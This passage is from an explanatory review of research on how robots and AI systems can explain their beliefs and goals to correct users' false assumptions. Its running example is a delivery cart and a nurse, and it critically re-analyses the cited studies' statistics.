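In two situations, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. Contrastive explanations improved participants' ratings of their own understanding in only one of the six situations, with a p-value of 0.04. If the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time.

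When the system guesses the foil, it can leave out what people want to know. In one of the situations, a robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation covered why it had not tossed the pancake instead, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which people who had never thought of tossing it may have wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative themselves. This helps people who know what they expected, but the nurse has no alternative to state, because the cart seems to be doing what she expected.

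### What people say they find useful

Most research on these explanations has asked people which ones they like. Harbers and colleagues based their guidelines on three small studies. In the first, eight navy instructors wrote explanations for the actions of virtual firefighters aboard a ship. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained one belief or goal and 26 contained two. In the second, 20 people with no experience of firefighting chose the most useful explanation for each of 16 actions. For actions that depended on a condition, 97 per cent of their choices were beliefs. In the third, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions. On average, they rated the goal that an action directly served as more useful than the belief. The researchers suggest that novices may need beliefs more because beliefs are harder to guess from the context. This could apply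 to the nurse, who is a novice with the cart. However, the studies also differed in their tasks and questions, so experience may not explain the difference in results.

The kind of explanation people prefer may also depend on their age. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) had a small humanoid robot perform actions to help manage type 1 diabetes and explain them to 19 children and 19 adults. The adults had a significantly stronger tendency than the children to prefer goal explanations.

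*The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) compared all four kinds of explanation on a larger scale. In the study, 468 people in the UK read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation. For example, the belief explanation for preparing a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Each person saw seven explanations of each kind and rated how useful each was for understanding the action, from 1 to 7, giving a total score between 7 and 49 for each kind.

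| Explanation | Median score | Equivalent rating per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Baseline | 20 | 2.9 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between beliefs and goals. The researchers report no standardised effect size, but their Friedman test result (χ² = 635.7, three degrees of freedom) corresponds to a Kendall's W of about 0.45. W ranges from 0, when participants show no agreement in how they rank the four kinds, to 1, when they all rank them identically. Most of the difference was between giving a reason and giving none. Replacing the baseline with a belief raised the median by 18 points, while adding a goal to a belief raised it by only 4.

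Kopecka and colleagues also subtracted each person's baseline score from their other three scores, to allow for people who rate everything highly. Beliefs then scored significantly higher than goals. However, subtracting the same number from two scores cannot change the gap between them, so the new result must come from leaving the baseline out of the test. The case for preferring beliefs to goals is therefore weak.

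Participants who liked the robot more gave higher ratings to every kind of explanation, including the baseline, which contained no new information. This suggests that the ratings partly measure how people feel about the robot.

In their own survey, Wang and colleagues found a much larger difference between explanations that gave beliefs and those that gave goals. They described surprising actions by a kitchen robot to 33 people from academic institutions, who rated six explanations of each action on a five-point scale. In one case, a user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and the robot first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, leaving the cups on the table. Explanations that gave the key facts behind the action scored 4.38 on average. Adding an unnecessary action lowered this to 4.06, and explanations that listed many of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations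 that gave only the high-level goal scored 1.59, and those that gave only the action scored 1.53.

Explanations that cited goals probably did so badly because the user had set those goals. Someone who has just asked a robot to load the dishwasher learns nothing from being told that it is loading the dishwasher. The nurse did not send the cart to its charger, so she would learn something from being told its goal. How useful a goal or belief seems depends on what the person already knows, which may be why these studies reached different conclusions about which is better.

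The researchers asked which explanations people preferred, found useful or trusted. None of them recorded a participant's false assumption about the system and then checked whether the participant still held it after reading the explanation. Ying and colleagues did not test this either. Their participants described a player's beliefs but received no explanations.

### When to explain

A cart that explained every stop and turn would soon become tiresome, so it also needs a rule for when to explain. Wang and colleagues asked participants how surprising they found each action and whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The analysis appears to treat the 120 answers as independent although they came from only 33 people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

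The researchers turned this finding into an algorithm. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, it explains that action and adds it to the list. To build the explanation, it collects the conditions that led it to adopt its current plans and looks for the next step that will change one of those conditions. In the kitchen, the resulting explanation is that the dishwasher is closed and the robot intends to open it. Wang and colleagues programmed a simulated household robot to do this, but did not test it with users.

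Under this rule, the cart would explain its stop at the glass door the first time and then treat such stops as expected. A nurse who started work the following week would see no explanation unless the cart kept a separate list for each person, which the researchers suggest as an option. Even a perfect measure of her surprise would not help, because she would think the cart had stopped to let her pass and would not be surprised.

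## How a system can find the user's mistake and answer it

A cart that explains itself only when someone asks or seems surprised will never correct the nurse. To choose an explanation that corrects her, the cart would need to estimate what she assumes about it. Some methods are given a description of the user's assumptions, while others infer them from what the user asks or does.

### The smallest change that makes a plan sensible

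In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues treat an explanation as a way of changing the user's model of the system until the system's plan makes sense, which they call model reconciliation. A model here consists of the facts at the start, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. R is the robot's model, and U is the user's version of it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines U as the user's estimate of the robot's model, which can differ from the user's own view of the world, as when the nurse is right about the corridor but wrong about the cart's model of it.

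Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot chooses a plan π\* that is the cheapest in R. The plan puzzles the user if C(π\*, U) > C\*(U), which means that the robot seems to have overlooked something cheaper. An explanation is a set of changes that turns U into a new model U′. It is complete if the robot's plan is now the cheapest there:

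C(π\*, U′) = C\*(U′)

The smallest set of changes that achieves this is called the minimally complete explanation. A program can find it by starting from U and trying changes until the plan becomes optimal. Every change must bring U closer to R. Otherwise, Chakraborti and colleagues note, a robot could justify its plan with statements that are false according to R.

To apply this to the cart, suppose it compares how long its options take instead of checking them in a fixed order, and the nurse knows it is going to its charger. Driving through the doorway takes one minute, letting a person through first adds another, and the long way round takes five. The cart has detected no person and believes there is a wall where the doorway is, so it plans to go the long way round. The nurse assumes the cart has detected her and knows about the door.

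| What the cart tells her | Cheapest plan in her updated model | Does the cart's plan make sense to her? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Let her through, then use the doorway (2 minutes) | No |
| "No person detected" | Use the doorway (1 minute) | No |
| "Wall ahead" | Go the long way round (5 minutes) | Yes |
| Both | Go the long way round (5 minutes) | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation is "Wall ahead". It explains the detour, but she can still believe that the cart has seen her. If the cart had to explain only the stop, the smallest explanation would be empty, because she already expects a cart that has seen her to stop. Model reconciliation corrects assumptions that make a plan look wrong, so it misses her most dangerous assumption, which makes the plan look right.

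Giving the changes different penalties, so that the program favors some over others, would not help as long as every change carries some penalty. The program would still leave out any change that the plan does not need. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several minimal explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are theoretically equivalent.

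Chakraborti and colleagues also define a stricter kind of explanation, which must still work whatever else the user later learns about the robot's model. In their example, a robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and crouch before it can move, and tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this wonders why Fetch tucks in its arm before carrying a block across the room, and "Moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to explain it. But if the user then learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan seems to lack a step. The stricter explanation avoids this by stating that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch and that moving requires crouching. At the glass door, "Wall ahead" already meets the stricter standard, because the detour would still make sense if the nurse learned that the cart had not detected her. The cart therefore doesn't need to tell her that.

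A system could instead list every difference between the two models, but the user might then overlook "No person detected" among them. In two of the three kinds of planning problem the researchers tried, the models differed in ten ways and the minimally complete explanation contained one to three changes. Finding this explanation can take a long time. For one problem, going from three differences to ten raised the search time from 18 seconds to nearly two hours.

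These tests involved no people, but in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) used a simulated search-and-rescue mission to study how people give and receive such explanations. They first asked 22 participants to justify a route to a teammate by correcting the teammate's out-of-date map. Twelve could give as much information as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10, who had to give as little as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

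Another 27 participants judged whether a robot's routes were the best available or merely passable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and could spend 5 points on an explanation, which showed corrections to their map. Those who bought one usually judged the route correctly. However, the researchers had told participants at the start that their map might differ from the robot's, so they already knew what kind of mistake to look for. The researchers also scored only their judgement of the route and didn't ask whether they had noticed a false assumption of their own.

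Participants bought explanations about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. The researchers attribute this to the game's penalties and the effort of checking a route. It may also mean that people will question behaviour that seems sensible when they know they could be wrong, but the nurse has not been warned of that possibility.

### When the system is wrong about the user

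The original method requires the robot to know U in advance. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes later work that relaxes this requirement by finding one explanation that suits several possible user models. The robot still needs some idea of what those models might be, and it can be wrong about them.

*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) uses an example to show how an explanation depends on what the explainer thinks the listener knows. The floor of a shared house is wet because it rained overnight and there is a hole in the roof. Mary knows both facts, Bob knows only about the hole, and Tom knows only about the rain, so Mary tells Bob about the rain and Tom about the hole. If she forgot that Bob had been there when they found the hole, she would tell him more than he needed. If she confused him with Tom, she would mention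 only the hole, and he would still not understand why the floor was wet. If she wrongly thought he already knew about the wet floor, she would say nothing.

Shvo and colleagues do not require anyone to ask for an explanation. An explainer can look for a discrepancy, which exists when one agent believes something and another believes the opposite. In symbols, where B<sub>i</sub> means "agent i believes that", a discrepancy about β is:

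B<sub>i</sub> β ∧ B<sub>j</sub> ¬β

An explainer who thinks that such a discrepancy exists can speak up unprompted. The nurse needs this, but the cart is in a worse position than Mary. Its failure to detect the nurse makes her assumption dangerous and also prevents the cart from finding out about it, because the cart has no record of anyone whose beliefs might differ from its own. Only a message that the cart shows to everyone, such as "No person detected" at every stop, could reach her.

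### Mistakes about what someone else believes

A person can know the facts and still be wrong about what somebody else believes. *Explaining the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, extends the approach to such cases. Alice, Bob and another Mary are on a rescue team, and Bob needs a medical kit, which he thinks is in room A. Alice and Mary think it is in room B, but Mary also thinks Bob knows this, so she expects him to go to room B. Alice has to tell Mary that Bob believes the kit is in room A, since telling her where it is would not help.

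Mary has the same problem as the nurse, who knows there is a door but doesn't know that the cart believes there is a wall. In the researchers' method, Alice predicts Bob's plan and what Mary expects it to be. She then checks whether she and Mary would agree on which plan Bob believes will work. If not, a planning program searches for messages that would bring Mary's view of Bob's beliefs into line with Alice's. One to three messages were enough in the researchers' test problems.

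They also tested the messages on 36 people recruited online, who played medics with a virtual assistant. In one scenario, participants had the wrong location for a supply tent, and the assistant gave them the right one. The share who chose the right place to go rose from 0 to 97 per cent. In the other, participants wrongly believed a human teammate had heard about the tent's new location. The assistant told them she had not, and they predicted where she would go.

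Nobody predicted this correctly beforehand. Afterwards, 80 per cent did according to the paper's text, but the reported average score is 0.72, and the other statistics fit the lower figure. So between a fifth and just over a quarter of participants still got it wrong immediately after reading what their teammate did not know. Like the players in the director game, they had the relevant fact but did not use it.

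The study had no control group, and the initial scores of zero are unsurprising because the researchers had misled everyone. The comparison mainly shows that most people can use a correction when given one. In the second scenario, a human teammate held the false belief, so the result may not apply to machines.

### Learning the user's mistake from a question

The wording of a question sometimes reveals what the user has assumed. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model picks out the object and the action in the question. It then compares them with the robot's lists of known objects, located objects and possible actions, and the first mismatch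 becomes the explanation.

| The user's question | What the user has assumed | The robot's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why can't you grasp the pineapple? | The robot knows what a pineapple is. | It does not know this object. |
| Why can't you grasp the purple mug? | The robot has located the mug. | It has not located it. |
| Why can't you cut the apple? | The robot knows how to cut. | It has no training for this action. |
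| Why can't you pour into the green mug? | The robot is ready to pour. | It believes that it is not holding a container of liquid. |
| Why can't you grasp the apple? | Something is preventing it. | It can grasp the apple. |

The robot therefore needs no complete model of the user. The user can also correct the robot. If the robot refuses to open a microwave because it believes the microwave is already open, the user can say it is closed, and the robot changes its record. If the nurse asked why the cart will not come through the glass door, the cart would mention the wall, and she could reply that it is a door. This exchange would correct the cart's false belief as well as hers. However, a mistaken user could also give the cart a new false belief this way.

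Besch and colleagues tested the software on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79 per cent of cases in which a condition for an action was not met. Some errors came from obscure names in the robot's records. For example, the robot stored a kitchen cabinet under the name of an IKEA product, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a glossary of such names raised the figure to 92 per cent. These percentages measure only whether the explanations were correct, and the researchers have not yet run a study with users. The robot can only help people who ask, and it cannot yet deal with someone who misunderstands its goal, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

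### Inferring the mistake from what people do

People also reveal their assumptions by acting on them. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) had people steer an avatar past a virtual agent on a grid, and found that their moves carried information about how they understood the agent. The nurse also reveals an assumption when she reaches for the door handle, but the cart could use this only if it could see her.

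In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a program that infers a person's assumptions about it and responds to them. A human teacher shows the program how to sort cards into two bins. The cards vary in colour, fill, number and shape, with three possibilities for each. A rule might be that red cards go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either. The teacher places one card at a time, and the program replies with a statement about the rule. When the teacher thinks the program has learned the rule, they try to end the session, but it continues if the program is still uncertain.

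Teachers can easily misjudge what the learner knows. A teacher who puts a card with red diamonds in bin 1 may think the colour rule is obvious, but the learner cannot tell whether the colour or the shape matters. In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, an earlier proposal for the project, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) point out that teachers can also underestimate a learner and repeat what it has already mastered. They suggest that the learner begin its statements with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". Without these words, a statement such as "Reds belong in Pile 1" sounds certain even when it is a guess.

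The learner keeps track of many combinations of a possible rule s and a possible teacher m. The description of each teacher includes what that teacher thinks the learner believes. After each card, the learner updates the weight b of every combination:

b<sub>t</sub>(s, m) ∝ P(o<sub>t</sub> | s, m) × Σ b<sub>t−1</sub>(s′, m′) × T(s, s′) × P(h<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t−1</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>)

P(o<sub>t</sub> | s, m) is the probability that this teacher would place the card the learner has just seen when teaching this rule. The sum runs over the earlier combinations and carries their weights forward. T allows the rule to change, though it stays the same during a session. The last term describes how the teacher's beliefs h change after the teacher's previous action a.

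The possible teachers differ in how biased they are. One bias is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. A teacher with this habit keeps placing red and blue cards because they resemble the rule, and neglects the cards that would rule out shape or number. The program scores how closely each card resembles a rule, and a parameter β sets how strongly that score influences each possible teacher. The other bias is confirmation bias, which leads teachers to expect the learner's replies to be about the rule they have in mind. The learner gives more weight to the possible teachers who would be likely to place the cards it sees. If those teachers are biased, it infers that the real teacher probably is too.

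It then compares what it believes with what the teacher seems to think it believes. Take a statement φ, such as "Red cards go in bin 1". Let p be the probability that the learner gives to φ, and q<sub>m</sub> the probability that teacher m thinks the learner gives to it. The discrepancy is the distance between them:

E<sub>m</sub> = |p − q<sub>m</sub>|

If each possible teacher attributes a single belief to the learner, and w<sub>m</sub> is the weight of teacher m, the value of speaking about φ is:

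V = p × Σ w<sub>m</sub> × q<sub>m</sub> × E<sub>m</sub>

When V exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose by experiment, the learner adds a second statement to its reply. For example, it may say that the teacher seems to want it to know that the rule is about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill. Otherwise, it only says how sure it is of some feature of the rule.

A simplified calculation shows the idea. The cart is now following a porter, whom it has detected. He goes through a door and walks on, apparently expecting the cart to come after him. The cart gives "The door is open" a probability of only 0.1. In one model of the porter, with a weight of 0.7, he thinks the cart gives it 0.9. In another, with a weight of 0.3, he thinks the cart gives it 0.2. The expected discrepancy is:

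0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

With a threshold of 0.5, the cart would tell him that he seems to expect it to follow, but that it believes the door is shut. If he had turned back to hold the door, the weights might have been 0.2 and 0.8. The expected discrepancy would then have been 0.24, and the cart would have said nothing.

This sum leaves out two of the weights in Callaghan and colleagues' formula, the cart's own probability p and the probability q<sub>m</sub> that the porter attributes to it. With both included, the result is:

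0.1 × (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.051

The full formula can never give more than 0.25, so it needs a lower threshold. It also ranks mistakes differently. If the cart gave the open door a probability of 0.5, the porter would be less wrong about the cart's belief, but V would rise to 0.135. A learner in a card game may benefit from concentrating on possibilities it still considers plausible. In a corridor, however, the formula would make the cart more likely to speak when it was unsure about the door than when it was almost certain that the door was shut, so the simplified sum would probably suit the porter better.

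### Better teaching without noticing

Callaghan and colleagues tested the learner in person with 35 people and analysed the results of 30, excluding three who had misunderstood the task and two for whom the software had failed. Each participant taught the new learner and two others, in an order that varied between participants. The other two did not model the teacher, but they sometimes made two statements about their confidence so that they gave a similar amount of information to the new learner. One made two statements whenever the new learner's method would have called for them, and the other did so at random times.

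The researchers measured how much the learner could learn from each card, as a share of what it could learn from the best available card. After replies with two statements, teachers chose significantly more informative cards with the new learner than with either of the others. After single statements, the new learner had a significant advantage only over the learner with random timing. The learner with matched timing also had this advantage, so the timing of the double statements may explain this part of the benefit. In their discussion, the researchers nevertheless claim an advantage over both baselines in both cases, which their tests do not support.

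Participants also rated the new learner's feedback as more useful. None of the other differences in their ratings was statistically significant.

| Average rating | New learner | Matched timing | Random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the feedback | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Relevance of the feedback | 3.17 | 3.03 | 2.90 |
| Confidence in understanding what the learner knew | 2.90 | 2.45 | 2.66 |
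| Confidence, on trying to end, that the learner knew the rule | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.02 |

Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people tended to teach the new learner better but "aren't necessarily aware it's happening". Many participants wrote that they found the learners equally easy to teach or could not tell them apart. If this reading is right, an explanation can improve what people do without their noticing their mistake, so better performance is not evidence that they noticed it.

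The learner's statements suggest how this could happen. A teacher who hears that the rule could still be about fill knows which possibility to rule out next. They can follow that hint to a better card without ever realizing they had assumed the learner had already worked that out.

Two measures of behaviour come closer to showing whether teachers knew what the learner knew. One is how often they tried to end the session too early, which means they had overestimated the learner. The other is how many unnecessary cards they placed after it had learned the rule, which means they had underestimated it. Teachers tried to end early somewhat less often with the new learner, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The number of unnecessary cards did not differ.

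But the study does not show that participants were unaware of their mistakes. With 30 people, it could have missed a modest rise in confidence. Confidence is also a poor measure of whether teachers noticed their mistakes, because a teacher who realises they have misjudged the learner may well become less confident of understanding it. The researchers did not ask participants which rules they thought the learner was still considering, or whether they had changed their minds about this, so it is also unknown how often the teachers actually held the false beliefs that the program inferred.

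## Experiments on telling people what a robot can perceive or believe

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, used a simpler task than the card game to find out what people assume a robot can perceive. They also tried to correct those assumptions in two ways, by letting people watch the robot and by telling them about its abilities.

### A robot behind a curtain

The 155 participants, aged about 25 on average, watched videos of Pepper, the robot from the study with the cups. An experimenter put a ball in the left of two baskets, drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the right basket. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was, and it pointed to a basket. This resembles the story of Maxi's chocolate, but the robot has a false belief only if it cannot see through the curtain. A participant who expects the robot to point left rather than right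 presumably thinks it did not see the ball being moved.

The researchers measured these predictions by eye tracking rather than by asking. They recorded which arm each participant glanced at before the robot moved. Glances can reveal assumptions that people act on but would not mention. However, in a typical trial only 38 per cent of participants glanced at either arm beforehand, so most provided no data.

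In experiment 1, 30 people saw a blackout curtain and 30 saw a transparent shower curtain. In experiment 2, another 30 saw the blackout curtain, with noisy containers instead of baskets. A person behind the curtain who knew the sounds could have worked out where the ball had gone.

| What participants saw | Expected the robot to point left | Expected it to point right |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout curtain, silent baskets | 11 | 2 |
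| Transparent curtain, silent baskets | 4 | 6 |
| Blackout curtain, noisy containers | 8 (as printed) | 0 (as printed) |

With the blackout curtain and silent baskets, most people assumed that the robot could see no more than they could have seen themselves. With the transparent curtain, they showed no clear expectation, but ten predictions are too few to detect anything less than a very large majority. None of these predictions was strictly right or wrong, because the robot in the videos could not see at all. They show what people assume when they first meet a robot. Most people's assumptions would be wrong for a robot that could see through cloth.

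The paper's report of experiment 2 contradicts itself. According to its coding, a glance to the left means that the participant thinks the robot could not hear the ball move. The paper reports that all eight glances went left, but concludes that participants thought the robot could hear the ball. If "left" is a misprint, participants credited the robot with a fairly sophisticated human ability, and Thellman and Ziemke rely on this reading when they call such human-centred assumptions strong. If the count is correct, participants expected the same thing as with the silent baskets, and nothing suggests that they credited the robot with hearing.

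### Learning by watching

In experiment 3, the participants from experiment 1 continued for a total of five trials. Behind the blackout curtain, the robot always pointed to the basket that now held the ball, as if it could see through the cloth. Behind the transparent curtain, it always pointed to the basket the ball had left, as if it could not see through the plastic. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

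| Trial | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| 2 | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| 3 | 19 of 26 (73%) |
| 4 | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 5 | 18 of 26 (69%) |

Most of the improvement came after people had seen the robot answer once. The upward trend is statistically significant (p = .003), although the test treats every prediction as if it came from a different person.

Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can "tune in" to a robot's unfamiliar senses. But participants could have learnt to predict the robot without learning anything about its senses. With the blackout curtain, they needed only the rule that the robot points to the ball, and with the transparent one, only the rule that it points to the empty basket. The ball changed sides in every trial, so they could also have noticed that the robot alternated between pointing left and right. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers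 could have asked participants whether the robot would notice somebody waving behind the curtain. The nurse could likewise learn that the cart always turns round at the glass door, and predict it perfectly there, but still assume at the next door that it had seen her.

### Telling people what the robot can perceive

Experiment 4 had 65 new participants, who watched three trials in a fixed order. Before each trial, 32 of them read a statement about the robot they were about to see, and the other 33 read nothing.

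| Trial | What the statement told participants | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout curtain | The robot can see through things that people cannot. | Where the ball is now |
| Transparent curtain | The robot cannot see through things that people can. | Where the ball was before |
| Noisy containers | The robot cannot locate objects by sound or see through opaque things. | Where the ball was before |

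The informed group made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63 per cent), and the uninformed group made 16 out of 36 (44 per cent). The difference was not significant (p = .106). Thellman and Ziemke call verbal information an inefficient tool and suggest that people's assumptions may have been too strong for such information to change.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. If each prediction counts as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is:

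0.187 ± 1.96 × √(0.632 × 0.368 / 38 + 0.444 × 0.556 / 36) = 0.187 ± 0.223

The statements may therefore have made predictions anywhere from 4 points worse to 41 points better. This range is probably too narrow, because one person could contribute up to three predictions. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 19 points would need about 107 predictions in each group. That would take some 94 people per group, because these participants produced little more than one usable prediction each. The paper reports an effect size of φ = 0.32, but the counts give 0.19. The result is inconclusive and doesn't show that telling people fails.

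In the trial with the blackout curtain, the informed group did significantly better, by 42 points (p = .020). The result would narrowly miss significance after a Bonferroni correction for the three trials, which lowers the threshold from .05 to about .017. The reported statistics imply roughly 31 predictions in that trial. If about half came from each group, the blackout trial accounts for nearly all of the overall difference.

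The information may have helped only in the blackout curtain trial because participants were told that the robot knew what they knew, so they could simply think of where the ball was. In the trials with the transparent curtain and the noisy containers, they were told that the robot lacked knowledge they had, so they had to predict its behaviour from a belief they knew to be false. The nurse would have to do the same after reading "No person detected". But a difference between trials this small could be due to chance. The statements may also have confused people. The robot could see through cloth in the first trial but not in the last, so anyone who thought it was the same robot had a reason to doubt what they read.

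Experiment 4 also offers some evidence about the contradiction in experiment 2. Suppose the uninformed group made 12 predictions in each trial and behaved like the people in the earlier experiments. If those people all glanced left when the containers were noisy, the uninformed group should make about 19 correct predictions. If they all glanced right, it should make about 7. It made 16, which is closer to 19 and so fits the printed count better than the paper's conclusion. This evidence is only indirect, since the earlier trials may have influenced the later ones.

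Even a clear success would not have shown that belief-and-goal explanations work, because the statements described what the robot could perceive in general, and participants read them before the robot acted. From "cannot see through the curtain", participants had to work out that the robot had missed the move, still believed the ball was on the left, and would therefore point left. An explanation such as "The robot believes the ball is in the left basket" leaves participants only the last step to work out. It might work better for that reason, but it also comes close to giving away the answer.

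More recent research suggests that information about a robot's abilities helps only a little. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), only one of four kinds of information, a version of the task success rate, significantly improved people's predictions of whether a robot would succeed. With it, they were right 61.9 per cent of the time. The researchers inferred each prediction from how confident people were that the robot would succeed. Participants also wanted to know what the robot could sense, such as colour or motion.

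*Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) tested notices telling viewers about computer-generated images and remote control in robot videos. Viewers judged what the robots could do 3.2 to 4.3 per cent more accurately while the notices were displayed, but the researchers could not detect the improvement afterwards. If people forget a robot's explanation as quickly, a single explanation will not protect them from wrong assumptions for long.

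Neither of these studies told people what a robot believed at a particular moment. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) proposes that future research test whether robots can correct people's impressions of them by stating their perceptual beliefs, or by using less human-like explanations when people overestimate them.

### Explaining why a robot failed

Experiments on related problems give some idea of what an explanation needs to contain. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) studied whether explanations help people without technical training find out why a robot has got stuck. Participants watched a simulated robot try to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They first saw six failures without explanations and had to identify the cause and a remedy for each. They then did the same for 12 new failures,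 this time with explanations for four of the groups. When the object was hidden behind something, the four groups' explanations differed as follows.

| Type of explanation | What it told participants |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and reason | It could not find the object because the object was hidden. |
| Last success and failed action | It finished scanning but could not find the object. |
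| Last success, failed action and reason | It finished scanning but could not find the object because the object was hidden. |

A fifth group continued without explanations. The analysis covered 70 people, after the researchers excluded 10 who had made no mistakes in the first part. Participants whose explanations included the reason for the failure improved significantly more at identifying causes than those who read no explanation or one that described only the robot's actions. Mentioning the last successful action also helped, and the fullest explanation worked best. The effects on choosing a remedy were weaker, which suggests that people who understand a failure do not always know how to fix it.

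Das and colleagues recorded what people thought before they received help but could not observe anyone correcting a particular mistake, because the later failures were new. The best explanations also contained the answer. Someone who reads that the object is hidden and then chooses "object hidden" as the cause may have understood the sentence without ever having believed in a different cause.

A real robot may lack the information needed to give the most helpful explanation. If it cannot find a cup, it may be unable to tell whether the cup is hidden or missing. In a second experiment with 41 people, explanations written by software helped participants identify causes, but the software appears to have used the simulator's record of where every object was. The cart has no such record. It can report that its map shows a wall, but not that the wall is really a door, because it would not have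 stopped if it had that information.

### Why a complete list may not be enough

Perhaps the cart could list everything it knows, so that it doesn't have to guess what the nurse has misunderstood. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people explanations of a program that recommended music. The explanations varied in soundness (how truthfully each part describes the program) and completeness (how much of the program they describe). A less sound explanation might present one musical feature as the reason for a choice that depended on a hundred decision trees. A less complete one might leave out how the program found listeners with similar tastes.

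After each song, up to eight in total, a researcher asked participants why the program had recommended it. The researchers scored participants' understanding from their correct and incorrect statements. Three of the four highest scores came from the group that received the soundest and most complete explanations. Those who received moderately sound and complete explanations mostly scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected them to do best. Each group had only four or five people, so these comparisons are suggestive at most.

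All 17 participants had a complete list of the information the program used, yet each of them at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. They apparently did not treat the list as complete. When asked whether the explanations included all the important details, they gave an average score of 13 out of 21. Similarly, the nurse could read an accurate list of everything the cart had detected, not find herself on it, and still not conclude that the cart had missed her.

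A list can still help, as one participant showed. She had read it several times when she asked whether the computer had access to the lyrics. The researcher refused to answer, so she looked at the list again and said, "Oh right, so probably not then." This is close to a recorded case of someone noticing a wrong assumption. She had already read the information she needed, but she used it only after putting her assumption into words. The nurse might also find "No person detected" more useful if she had first asked herself whether the cart had detected her.

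### Robots that correct beliefs about the surroundings

Two experiments from 2025 tested robots that tell people about changes they have missed. In *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), participants watched three coloured balls go into three boxes. While they were out of the room filling in a questionnaire, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. When they came back, they asked the robot, Pepper, for the balls in a particular order. For 48 people, Pepper went along with their mistaken ideas of where the balls were. For the other 50, it pointed to the correct box and, if they objected, explained that the ball had moved.

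Only eight of the 50 (16 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 29 per cent) accepted the correction, often because they trusted technology in general. Some of the others were suspicious of the robot or trusted the experimenter more, and several suggested that the robot should have explained in more detail what had happened.

In Shvo and colleagues' rescue game, by contrast, nearly everyone acted on the assistant's correction. Those participants had only been told the wrong location, while the people in this experiment had watched the balls go into the boxes and had to trust the robot over what they had seen.

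To accept "Wall ahead," the nurse would also have to give up her own view of what is there, but she could accept "The cart's map shows a wall here" without doing so. She has less reason to doubt a statement about the map, since the cart's software can access it and she can't. The low acceptance rate may therefore not apply to explanations of a robot's own beliefs. It does show that people can notice a conflict and still keep their original view.

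*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, run online. The 110 participants saw where a teddy bear and a ball lay. Fog then covered the scene, and the toys changed places. The participants then chose which toy a virtual robot should tidy up first. The experiment used four versions of the robot.

| Version | What the robot did at the first toy |
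|---|---|
| Reports and asks | Told the participant about the swap and asked which toy to pick up |
| Reports | Told the participant about the swap and picked up the toy |
| Follows the choice | Said it was picking up the toy the participant had suggested |
| Ignores the choice | Went to the other place and said it was picking up the object |

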